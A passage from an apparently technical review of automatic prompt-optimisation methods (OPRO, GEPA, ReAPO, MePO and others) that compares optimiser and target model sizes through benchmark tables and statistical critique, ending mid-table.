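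With newer models, the benefit depends on how much room the starting prompt leaves for improvement. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to optimise prompts for GPT-5.4 mini. On a very hard object-counting task, accuracy rose from 18% to 20% with ProTeGi, 44% with TextGrad and 52% with STEVE. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, the starting prompt already scored 98.0%, and STEVE raised this to 98.3%, a gain of three correct answers out of 1,009.

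### Whether a stronger optimiser helps

In the experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo as the target, GPT-5 was no better an optimiser than GPT-4o. Over the ten benchmarks, STEVE averaged 80.7% with GPT-5 and 83.8% with GPT-4o, and TextGrad averaged 74.5% and 76.3%. I wouldn't conclude that GPT-5 is worse, because something else varied between these runs. On questions about a table of penguins, the starting prompt scored 80.8% in the GPT-4o runs and 63.5% in the GPT-5 runs, although the target was the same and no optimiser had yet changed the prompt.

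In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for strong optimisers. Their method, RPT, tests the prompt on the whole training set instead of a small batch. A model criticises every wrong answer, and the program groups the criticisms into recurring types of failure. The optimiser then receives a report on these types, along with the reports from all earlier steps. RPT thus keeps a long record of written feedback, much as OPRO keeps a long record of scores.

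The target was always GPT-4.1. The table gives RPT's test scores, with GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini as the optimiser.

| Task | Seed | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.5 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 |
| Formula: financial calculations | 72.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |

GEPA's average score on the same tasks barely differed between optimisers, at 61.5% with GPT-5 and 61.3% with GPT-5 mini. ACE, which adds lessons to a list of strategies, also scored about the same with both, at 71.2% and 71.6% respectively. A stronger optimiser may help mainly when the method gives it a lot to interpret. RPT requires the optimiser to work out which failures persist, which earlier edits helped and what to change next. On this evidence, a method that requires less interpretation may suit a smaller optimiser better.

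The absolute scores are harder to compare because the methods started from different prompts. GEPA's starting prompt scored only 40.6% on LiveBench-Math. MIPRO, which relies on scores, beat GEPA on average with two of the four optimisers tested and lost with the other two, so the large lead reported in GEPA's own paper does not always hold.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's edits matched the failures it was given. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 gave advice on connecting facts more often after failures to connect facts, but it gave advice on the form of the answer after nearly every kind of failure. On the financial problems, it added similar general safeguards in response to many different failures. GPT-5 may therefore diagnose errors better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but some of its advice still seems generic.

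### When optimisation does worse than a fixed prompt

The least favourable recent result for both approaches is in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), which tested several optimisers on a set of hard arithmetic word problems, with GPT-4o mini as the main model and five runs per method.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 62.4 |
| OPRO | 62.4 |
| GEPA, Singh's version | 34.0 |
| MAGE, which adds memory and other parts to GEPA | 46.4 |
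| Fixed chain-of-thought prompt for mathematics | 70.0 |

OPRO returned the seed prompt unchanged in all five runs. GEPA and MAGE changed it and made it much worse, while an unoptimised prompt did best. Singh concludes that an optimiser given only scores cannot move away from the seed, and that optimising with written feedback overfits when there are few training questions.

The experiment is too small to support such general claims. Singh wrote new versions of the methods and ran them for three iterations, with 30 training questions and 50 test questions. OPRO's failure shows only that three iterations were not enough. With 50 questions, the standard error of the seed's score is nearly 7 points, so the fixed prompt's lead over the seed could be chance. GEPA's drop of 28 points is too large to be explained by chance.

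Overfitting doesn't explain the drop well. An overfitted prompt should do very well on its training questions, but in the one run with published training scores, GEPA's training accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%. The seed scored 33.3% in training and 62.4% on the test, a large gap for a prompt that had not yet been optimised. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh puts the seed's accuracy at about 33%, and by that measure GEPA's 34.0% would not be a drop. The training and test scores may have been measured differently.

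Some of the training scores are also impossible. The appendix gives several as 41.7%, which would be 12.5 correct answers out of 30, and Singh notes that they need checking. The scores would match 5 correct answers out of 12, the number of training questions in a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. In that experiment the seed already scored about 70%, and GEPA reached 71.1%, so the collapse did not recur.

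The advice to try a good fixed prompt first is still sensible, because it takes almost no effort. MIPROv2 offers some further support. With a chain-of-thought format, the system scored 71.1% before optimisation and 68.9% afterwards, a difference well within the noise.

Singh also tested MAGE on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model acting as a phone assistant, with Llama 3.1 8B as the optimiser. The assistant had to call a cab-booking tool for every transport request. It did so for 1 of 20 requests with the original prompt and about 19 of 20 after two iterations. The same tool was correct in all 20 cases, so a single rule was enough. There was also no separate test set. Even so, the optimiser found the rule, and the much smaller assistant followed it.

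## Replications on smaller models

In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested whether OPRO works when a smaller model both writes the instructions and follows them. They concluded that small models cannot optimise their own prompts. Later papers have repeated this, but the results in *Revisiting OPRO* are more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

### OPRO on Llama 2 and Mistral

The test used GSM8K and five models: three chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, and Google's much stronger Gemini Pro. Each model wrote its own instructions. The settings followed those of Yang and colleagues, but each run lasted 100 steps. Each instruction served as the opening words of the target model's answer.

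The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The two baselines are "Let's think step by step" on its own and the same sentence with two worked examples.

| Model | Step by step | With two examples | OPRO | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.26 | 24.87 | 29.81 | The correlation is present |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52 | 38.13 | 32.13 | Using the provided information, we can find the solution |
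| Llama 2 13B | 32.75 | 37.15 | 31.24 | Let's think about |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.35 | 48.67 | 27.98 | The correlation is present |
| Gemini Pro | 71.29 | 69.67 | 76.92 | A long phrase about following a rigorous method for school mathematics |

OPRO beat both baselines for the weakest and strongest models and lost to both for the three in between. For Llama 2 13B, it scored 1.5 points below "Let's think step by step", a difference of less than one standard error that could be chance. The other four differences from that baseline are about three standard errors or more.

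Zhang and colleagues also compared the instructions the models wrote. Gemini Pro's instruction mentions grade-school mathematics, which they take as a sign that the model understood the task. The one from Llama 2 13B reads like an unfinished copy of "Let's think step by step". The researchers recommend that people with small models use chain-of-thought prompts instead of OPRO.

The researchers had come to doubt small optimisers after trying to repeat Yang and colleagues' line-fitting test with Llama 2 13B. Their paper prints one reply, in which the model proposed no numbers. It wrote instead that it had tried gradient descent without success, and asked for help finding a better pair. This reply is a complete failure, but one transcript can't show how often the model failed, and the paper gives no success rate.

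*Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning* (2025) offers somewhat better evidence on this point. It gave small models a record of earlier training runs and asked each model ten times for the best learning rate. The answers varied widely, especially from models with fewer parameters, and some ignored the instructions. Varied answers do less harm in OPRO, which samples eight proposals and tests them all. A reply with no usable proposal wastes a call in either case.

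### Directions and costs

The wording of the directions in the meta-prompt made a large difference to Llama 2 13B's results. Yang and colleagues' wording led to the 31.24% in the table. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write three variants of it, which led to the instructions "The precise answer is" (22.82%), "Congratulations! You're a math genius!" (17.59%) and "Now, let's try another problem:" (10.39%).

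The variants differed in their sample instructions and scores as well as their wording. Two of the results resemble those samples. The variant that included "Now find the answer." produced "Now, let's try another problem:", and the one that included "The numeric answer to this question is:" produced "The precise answer is". An optimiser that mostly imitates its prompt would behave like this, though two cases are weak evidence.

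The 10.39% score is hard to explain by poor optimisation alone. A run of 100 steps yields up to 800 instructions, and the loop keeps the best. Llama 2 13B scored 22.82% with the plain phrase "The precise answer is", so it would be surprising if none of 800 instructions had beaten 10.39%. The optimiser may have produced very few usable instructions under those directions, but the paper does not report how many were tested.

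Zhang and colleagues measured word counts and running time only for Gemini Pro. Reaching the best instruction took about 96,000 words of input, 170,000 words of output and 21 hours, while the "Let's think step by step" baseline took 4 hours.

These times suggest that Gemini Pro found its best instruction early. A full run needs about 209,000 answers from the target model. If the 4 hours were spent answering the 1,319 test questions, a full run at the same speed would take 26 days. The other 17 hours would allow about 5,600 answers, or fewer than three steps. This estimate would be wrong if the search made many calls at once, but it fits the early gains in Yang and colleagues' GSM8K run.

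### Whether size explains the results

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, though it should have done better if small models fail because they are small. The 7-billion model gained 5.6 points over "Let's think step by step", as much as Gemini Pro did, while the 70-billion model lost 11.4 points. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting all the Llama models as small, but a category that broad is of little use for drawing conclusions about 7-billion models.

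OPRO's scores for the four smaller models are close together, between 28.0% and 32.1%, while their scores with the baseline prompt, "Let's think step by step", range from 24.3% to 39.4%. Most of the variation in OPRO's apparent success therefore comes from the baseline. Llama 2 7B did poorly with that prompt, which made it easy to beat, and Llama 2 70B did well.

In the sample meta-prompt, the search starts from weaker instructions than "Let's think step by step", such as "The answer is" and "Let's solve the problem". OPRO keeps its best instruction, so it should rarely end up much worse than its seeds, but it can still do worse than a sentence it never tried. The table therefore shows that three models didn't find an instruction as good as "Let's think step by step". It doesn't show how much each model improved on its own starting point, which would test more directly whether the loop works.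 Including the sentence among the seeds would probably have prevented most of the losses.

In the original experiments, Yang and colleagues put instructions at the start of the answer only for the model without instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues did so for every model, including their Llama models, which were instruction-tuned chat versions. This position encourages the optimiser to write short openings instead of explaining how to solve the problems. It can't fully explain the smaller models' weaker results, because the baseline sentence was in the same position and Gemini Pro still improved.

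The main experiment also can't show whether the optimiser or the target caused the poor results, since both change together. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them once, by keeping Llama 2 13B as the optimiser and using Gemini Pro as the target, or scorer. They report a 5% increase in accuracy. They conclude that Llama 2 13B had been a poor scorer and, because the increase was small, that as an optimiser it could not make use of a better one.

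Neither conclusion is secure, because it is unclear what the 5% refers to. With the same baseline sentence, Gemini Pro scored 38.5 points higher than Llama 2 13B, so replacing the target should have raised accuracy by far more than 5 points even if the instructions had stayed the same. The 5% may be the improvement during the run, or it may measure how well the resulting instruction worked on some other model. The paper doesn't test the reverse, with Gemini Pro writing instructions for Llama.

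Later descriptions of the finding sometimes go beyond the evidence. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, apparently citing this paper, reports that smaller models have difficulty using long histories, but Zhang and colleagues never varied the length of the history.

### Long prompts for specialised tasks

Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, tested OPRO on newer small models and much longer prompts. Each run started from a hand-written template with five worked examples. Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each edited their own prompts. After these small models produced poor results, Hazman and colleagues repeated the OPRO runs with Qwen2.5 32B.

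The table gives test scores before and after OPRO. The scores are accuracies, except on TAT-QA, which uses F1.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA: biomedical research | 43.8 → 29.5 | 31.7 → 34.5 | 58.2 → 28.4 | 70.4 → 56.1 |
| ETHOS: hate speech | 70.3 → 59.7 | 39.1 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 0.0 | 89.0 → 89.7 |
| TAT-QA: tables and text | 24.9 → 35.0 | 10.9 → 29.5 | 40.5 → 38.9 | 37.0 → 63.2 |
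| ConvFinQA: financial formulas | 34.5 → 17.8 | 19.6 → 5.5 | 61.9 → 53.6 | 37.0 → 69.4 |

OPRO improved 3 of the 12 results for the small models and lowered their scores by an average of 13 points. With Qwen2.5 32B, it improved 3 of 4 results and raised scores by an average of 11 points. These results are better evidence than the GSM8K results that capability affects how well OPRO works, because the baseline is the prompt the search started from.

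Some of Qwen's gain may have come from a poor initial prompt, though. With that prompt it scored 37.0% on ConvFinQA, compared with 61.9% for the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Qwen has 32 billion parameters and is unlikely to be that much worse at finance, so the prompt probably didn't suit it, perhaps because of the required form of the answer. On ETHOS, Qwen improved by less than a point.

The search also had very little information to work with. To limit costs, Hazman and colleagues scored instructions on only ten training questions per step, with a new random sample each time. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for how much better the luckiest of k equally good prompts will seem to be on n questions:

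(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference in score between two prompts. If two prompts give different results on a quarter of the questions, σ is 0.5. The luckiest of eight equally good prompts would then seem about 32 points better on ten questions, and about 6 points better on the 261 questions that Yang and colleagues used. The formula overestimates this advantage when k is small, but the noise is still about five times as large on ten questions as on 261. Changing the questions at every step adds more noise to comparisons between old and new instructions.

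The worst result, a fall from 83.0% to zero on ETHOS, can't be explained by noise. OPRO had changed the two permitted labels to "Positive" and "Negative", so the grader rejected every answer. Three more runs gave the same score. The optimiser made a mistake in writing this prompt, but the search should then have discarded it, because a prompt with invalid labels should score zero on any ten questions and the original would almost certainly score higher. Either the program graded answers differently during the search, or it didn't keep the original prompt as a candidate.

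PromptWizard, which also has a language model rewrite the prompt, improved 5 of the 12 results in the table of scores. For TAT-QA, PromptWizard copied a training question about net sales of cheese into the instructions for Llama 3.2 3B. The model then tried to answer the cheese question whatever the user had asked, and its score fell from 24.9 to 2.9.

RL-Prompt uses reinforcement learning to choose extra words and has no language model rewriting the prompt, so a weak optimiser model can't be the reason it lowered 10 of the 12 results. The small search budget and the long prompts probably made the task difficult for every method.

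Hazman and colleagues' own method makes smaller edits, such as moving a sentence, deleting a phrase or paraphrasing one part. It tests populations of prompts and always keeps the best so far. It improved 10 of the 12 results, and a final local search raised this to 11, although one of those gains was only 0.1 points. Better prompts could therefore improve the small models' results. The small models could also help write those prompts, since about a third of the edits were paraphrases or summaries by the language model. They did much worse when they had to rewrite a long prompt in one go.

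### Small target models with a strong optimiser

Many current methods use a separate model to write the small model's prompt. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which describes this separation as the usual design, uses a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to optimise prompts for a 9-billion-parameter one. However, a strong optimiser doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, studied models that direct users' questions to an expert system for law, finance or healthcare, and reject everything else. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

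2ab / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy on valid questions and b is the accuracy on questions that the model should reject. A model that rejects everything gets a score of zero.

One replication tested four kinds of prompt on seven models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The first was a plain hand-written prompt, and the second put it in the standard format of the DSPy framework. The third added worked examples, chosen by testing several sets. For the fourth, GEPA revised the third prompt, using OpenAI's gpt-5.4 as the optimiser.

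| Target model | Plain | DSPy format | Chosen examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.55 | 93.56 | 95.74 | 95.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.79 | 77.99 | 90.87 | 82.94 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 54.29 | 83.05 | 78.66 | 81.58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B 5B | 93.81 | 89.70 | 94.19 | 89.88 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.97 | 92.51 | 92.51 | 91.72 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.58 | 80.64 | 70.43 | 81.61 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.35 | 20.17 | 67.79 | 48.92 |

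GEPA was not the best option for any of the seven models. It beat the plain prompt for three of the seven, and for five of the seven it ended with a lower score than the prompt with examples it had started from.

With the plain prompt, Mistral 7B rejected 99% of unsuitable questions but handled only 70% of valid ones correctly. The chosen examples raised accuracy on valid questions to 88% and lowered rejection only to 94%. GEPA raised accuracy to 92%, but rejection fell to 75%.

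GEPA had only 30 validation questions on which this could show up, although the test combines ten datasets. Šléher and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. They argue that the models had the subject knowledge but did not reliably answer with one of the four permitted labels. Examples show the required form directly, so a rewritten instruction can add little.

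This study shows that a small target model can end up with a worse prompt even when the optimiser is strong, so a small optimiser is not always the cause of a poor result. The study did not test whether small models can optimise their own prompts, because gpt-5.4 wrote the revisions.

### Recent small models as their own optimisers

*GREATERPROMPT* (2025) still says that written-feedback methods often perform poorly with small models, and uses gradients from the model's weights instead. Other recent results are more favourable to written feedback, and the clearest success is still Qwen3 8B using GEPA to optimise its own prompts.

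However, Qwen3 8B had a good deal of help diagnosing errors. Its largest gains were 20 points on HotpotQA and 17 on HoVer. On both tasks, a program with access to the reference data listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found. The model had to turn this into general advice, but it didn't have to work out what had gone wrong. Agrawal and colleagues also tried combining prompts from different branches of the search, which raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by about a point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5 points. They attribute the drop to the settings, which were the same for both models, rather than to the smaller model's ability.

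In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) ran a less favourable test of GEPA on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model answered the questions, criticised its own errors and rewrote its own prompt.

Zhou and Cheng also developed a new method. To avoid GEPA's slow full validation of every promising prompt, it first builds a pool of 100 prompts using much cheaper tests:

1. An existing prompt answers 15 training questions.
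2. The program forms five groups of three questions, each with at least one error.
3. For each group, the model criticises the answers and rewrites the prompt.
4. A new prompt joins the pool if it scores higher than the old one on the same three questions.

When the pool is full, the program tests 20 of the prompts on the whole validation set and returns the best. In the version shown below, a small neural network helps choose the 20. It favours prompts with high predicted scores and prompts unlike those already tested.

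The table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over three runs of the final prompt. "Pool" is Zhou and Cheng's method.

| Benchmark | Llama: start | Llama: GEPA | Llama: pool | Qwen: start | Qwen: GEPA | Qwen: pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA: graduate-level questions | 17.0 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| LiveBench-Math | 7.4 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 56.8 |
| IFBench | 31.0 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 41.2 |
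| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 9.3 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 25.8 |
| HotpotQA | 32.3 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Average | 19.4 | 21.3 | 22.8 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

GEPA improved five of the ten results, and nearly all of its average gain came from HotpotQA. On the other four benchmarks, its average effect was +0.2 points for Llama and −0.5 for Qwen. The pool method improved all ten results, and its average gains outside HotpotQA were 1.8 points for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, since the test sets had 300 questions or fewer. But improving all ten would be unlikely if the method did nothing, and choosing the 20 prompts at random still improved eight.

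This suggests that a small model doesn't have to be a reliable optimiser if the program selects well. A test on three questions is very weak, because a prompt can pass with one extra correct answer, so the pool must contain many mediocre prompts. The full validation then finds a good one. The early tests of APE with small models had supported the same conclusion.

HotpotQA may be an easy case for self-optimisation. Zhou and Cheng's grader accepts only an exact match after minor tidying, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores zero. A model can gain many points from an instruction to give only the name or date, and neither model needs much insight to write that instruction.

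Results from larger target models support this explanation. Giummarra and colleagues used GEPA with Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger optimiser, to write prompts for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA, GEPA returned Qwen's one-line seed prompt unchanged, and DeepSeek's F1 score fell from 81.5% to 80.9%. Both models already gave short answers with the seed prompt. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek.

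A strong optimiser gained nothing on the dataset where much weaker ones had gained 9 to 20 points. The set-ups differed, but comparing gains can make a small optimiser look better than it is if it started from a worse prompt.

### Whether the size needed has fallen

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how well OPRO works. With OPRO, Llama 2 70B ended up 11 points below the standard prompt "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K. In *CAPO*, the newer Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Mistral Small both gained from OPRO on the same dataset. Newer training may well explain the difference, but *CAPO* measures gains against ordinary starting prompts, which are easier to beat than "Let's think step by step".

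With written feedback, models of 8 or 9 billion parameters can now improve their own prompts on some tasks. The methods have changed along with the models, so these results don't show that better models alone have cut the required size from above 70 billion parameters to below 10 billion in two years. Llama 3.1 8B is a 2024 model, only slightly newer than the Llama 3 8B that OPRO harmed on two of Hazman and colleagues' four tasks. Its gains in 2026 came from a method that showed the model its errors and properly tested many more prompts. None of these studies ran OPRO's loop, which gives the model only scores as feedback, on Qwen3.5 9B. That test would show how much of the progress is due to the model.

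The evidence for models below 8 billion parameters is weaker. With OPRO, Llama 3.2 3B improved its own prompt on one of four tasks. But the same model improved on all four with Hazman and colleagues' method. In that method, the model only had to paraphrase or shorten parts of a prompt, and a program made the other edits.

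## Experiments that change one model's role at a time

When a small model fails to improve its own instruction, the fault may lie at any of four points in the loop. The optimiser may write poor proposals, or eight near-copies of the same one. It may misread the trajectory, so that later proposals are no better than early ones. The scores may be too noisy to show which proposal is best. Or the target may be unable to follow a better instruction when the search finds one. In self-optimisation, all of these produce the same disappointing score, but they predict different results when only one model changes:

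| Explanation | Stronger optimiser, same target | Stronger target, same optimiser | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or near-identical proposals | Larger gain, even in the first round | Little change | Test a large pool of proposals thoroughly |
| Misread trajectory | Larger gain, but only in later rounds | Little change | Attach the scores to the wrong instructions |
| Noisy scores | Little change, unless the proposals become more varied | Little change, unless the scores become clearer | Keep both models and improve the scoring |
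| Target cannot follow | Little change | Larger gain from the same instructions | Show the target how to apply the instruction |

These predictions are about gains, not final scores. A stronger target scores higher with almost any instruction, so each target needs its own baseline. This made the scorer swap in *Revisiting OPRO* hard to interpret. Other studies change both roles at once. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B had more trouble optimising its own prompt than the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and attributes this to Mistral's size. But Mistral was both the optimiser and the target, so the result doesn't show which role caused the trouble.

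### How similar proposals make noise worse

The following is an illustration, not a result from a study. Suppose the true accuracies of eight proposals have a standard deviation of q points, and that measuring them adds independent noise with a standard deviation of n points. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest of the eight scores will on average be 1.42 √(q² + n²) above the mean. Only a fraction q² / (q² + n²) of that lead is real, so picking the top scorer gains

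1.42 q² / √(q² + n²)

The table gives this gain in points. Noise is the standard error, which is 2.8 points for OPRO's 261 GSM8K questions and 6.5 points for 50 questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

| True spread q | No noise | n = 2.8 | n = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 point | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Noise of 2.8 points in the scores removes about a sixth of the gain when the proposals are varied, and two thirds of an already small gain when they are near-copies. Testing on four times as many questions would halve the noise, but would raise the gain from near-copies only from 0.5 to 0.8 points. More varied proposals would help much more, provided they were no worse on average. The real noise is somewhat below 2.8 points, because all eight proposals are tested on the same questions.

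A stronger optimiser may therefore succeed just because its proposals differ more, even if it reads the scores no better.

### Replacing only the optimiser

In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4.1 mini as the target and used either the same model or GPT-5 as the optimiser. In their method, ReAPO, the optimiser is an agent that runs the current prompt on the training set, examines up to 15 of the worst answers and rewrites the prompt. After five or six rounds, the program returns the prompt with the best training score. In an ablation, the optimiser received only the overall score from each round. The table gives test scores in per cent.

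| Task | Mini, full traces | GPT-5, full traces | Mini, scores only | GPT-5, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.5 | 68.2 | 39.3 | 66.8 |
| HoVer | 54.3 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 58.5 |
| IFBench | 50.8 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 61.6 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 59.8 |

With full traces, GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini only on HoVer. With scores alone, GPT-4.1 mini never beat the original prompt on HotpotQA, while GPT-5 did almost as well as it had with full traces. The target model was the same throughout, so its ability to follow instructions can't explain the difference.

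GPT-5, though, seems to have written good prompts for familiar tasks from prior knowledge, and probably not by reading the scores better. Dumitrescu and colleagues repeated the ablation on business tasks that are unlikely to appear in GPT-5's training data. On scheduling meetings, GPT-5 raised the original prompt's score from 51.4% to 71.1% with full traces, but lowered it to 36.1% with scores alone. On writing database queries, a common task, removing the traces lowered the score by less than a point. These results support the explanation that weak optimisers write poor proposals. They provide little evidence about reading a trajectory, because the optimiser saw only a handful of scores.

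In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 7B Chat as the target, GPT-4's instructions scored 0.8 points lower than GPT-3.5's when the models were given no history, but 0.4 points higher when they were given similar past instructions. GPT-4 may have used the history better, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

A 9-billion-parameter model can optimise prompts well when given full traces. Dumitrescu and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B optimise its own prompts with ReAPO and also gave it the prompts that GPT-4.1 mini had written for itself.

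| Task | Original prompt | Qwen's own prompt | GPT-4.1 mini's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| HoVer | 36.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 65.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 63.2 | 71.6 | 71.4 |

Qwen's own prompts were better on average. The comparison changes more than the optimiser, since GPT-4.1 mini had tuned its prompts to a different target, but a weak optimiser is unlikely to have done so well.

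### Replacing only the target

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser throughout and changed only the target model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with the original prompt and with the best of up to six optimisation methods. Selecting the best method slightly inflates the second figure.

| Target model | Original | Best | Tokens written per move |
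|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | 12 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 | 1,529 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 8,227 |

The weakest target gained nothing, which fits the explanation that some targets can't use better instructions. Ma and colleagues found more direct evidence when Llama 2 ignored simple added requests more than half the time. But a target's size is a poor predictor of how well it follows a prompt. When one of ReAPO's prompts told the target to keep private details out of requests to an outside model, GPT-4.1 mini scored 88.9% for privacy and Qwen3.5 9B scored 96.1%.

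The two strongest target models in chess also gained almost nothing. They still failed on two thirds of the puzzles, so they had plenty of room to improve. Both reason at length before each move, and may already have been making the checks that a better instruction would add.

Other results show that strong targets can gain a good deal. In *GFlowPO*, GPT-4.1 gained six points. The gain was not specific to one method, since GEPA did almost as well, but worked examples added almost nothing. The experiment used only tasks that left room for improvement, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are. With ReAPO, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 raised its own scores on HotpotQA, HoVer and AIME by an average of 10.4 points, and the 9-billion-parameter version gained an average of 12.0.

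Strong targets gained most on the business tasks. With GPT-5 as both optimiser and target, ReAPO raised meeting scheduling from 44.0% to 85.9%, and GEPA raised an insurance claims task from 57.3% to 90.3%. Neither method raised customer inquiry routing above 75.5%. A strong target gains little from advice on how to reason, but a prompt can supply a company's own procedures, which the model can't infer.

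### Whether large models' prompts overwhelm small ones

A stronger optimiser could make matters worse if small targets struggle with complicated instructions. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* that the long, instruction-heavy prompts that large models write can overwhelm small ones. They compared several models that rewrite each question before the target answers it. FIPO has 70 billion parameters and was trained on prompts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. BPO has 7 billion parameters and was trained on prompts that GPT-3.5 had improved. MePO, their own rewriter, also has 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five benchmarks, including GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

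| Target | Original | Target's own rewrite | BPO | FIPO | MePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.43 | 31.06 | 29.91 | 30.41 | 31.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.79 | 61.84 | 58.34 | 62.38 | 63.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.15 | 33.47 | 35.59 | 34.02 | 38.17 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.05 | 42.92 | 43.84 | 45.97 | 48.37 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.67 | 71.29 | 71.47 | 72.89 | 74.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.77 | 51.45 | 52.96 | 53.15 | 57.07 |

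These averages support the argument only weakly. FIPO, the rewriter most likely to overwhelm a small target, beat the target's own rewriting for five of the six models, all but the smallest. BPO did worse than self-rewriting for the two smallest targets, and for Llama 3.2 3B it did slightly worse than no rewriting. Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on losses on individual benchmarks and on sample answers that went off topic. They didn't test the effect of length directly by shortening a prompt while keeping its content.

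MePO's results are stronger. To find out what makes a prompt good, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite 5,000 questions five times each and answer every version. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and described what the better prompts had in common. Those shared features became four guidelines: be clear, use precise language, include brief cues for reasoning, and keep all the original information. Qwen2.5 7B then rewrote a larger set of prompts under these guidelines. Zhu and colleagues kept about 40,000 cases in which the new prompt led to a better answer that also scored above 8.

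They used these pairs to train Qwen2.5 7B with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β [ log M(c|x)/M₀(c|x) − log M(r|x)/M₀(r|x) ] )

Here x is the input, c the better prompt, r the worse one, M the model being trained and M₀ the model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training makes c more likely relative to r than it was at the start. Afterwards, the rewriter needs no trajectory, scores or search.

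When four of the small targets rewrote their own questions, giving them the guidelines instead of a general request to improve the question raised their averages by about 2 to 4 points. Training the separate rewriter added another 1 to 3 points. Some poor proposals from small models therefore come from vague directions.

MePO's gains may overstate what better wording can do, because a rewriter that sees each question can solve part of it. In one example, the original question is unclear about whether 2% interest is monthly or total, and MePO's version specifies "total". Qwen2.5 7B is also much stronger than Llama 2 7B, whose GSM8K score rose from 15.1% to 25.3%. For Llama 3.3 70B, MePO added two points on BIG-Bench Hard but lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, from 95.0% to 92.3%.

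### Moving an instruction between models

In *PMPO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised one fixed instruction for each of five models, then tested each instruction on the other four. The task, from BIG-Bench Hard, asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so guessing scores about 50%. In the table below, the columns show which model the instruction was optimised for, and the rows show which model followed it.

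| Target | Qwen 0.5B's | DeepSeek 1.5B's | Llama 8B's | Qwen 14B's | Qwen 32B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
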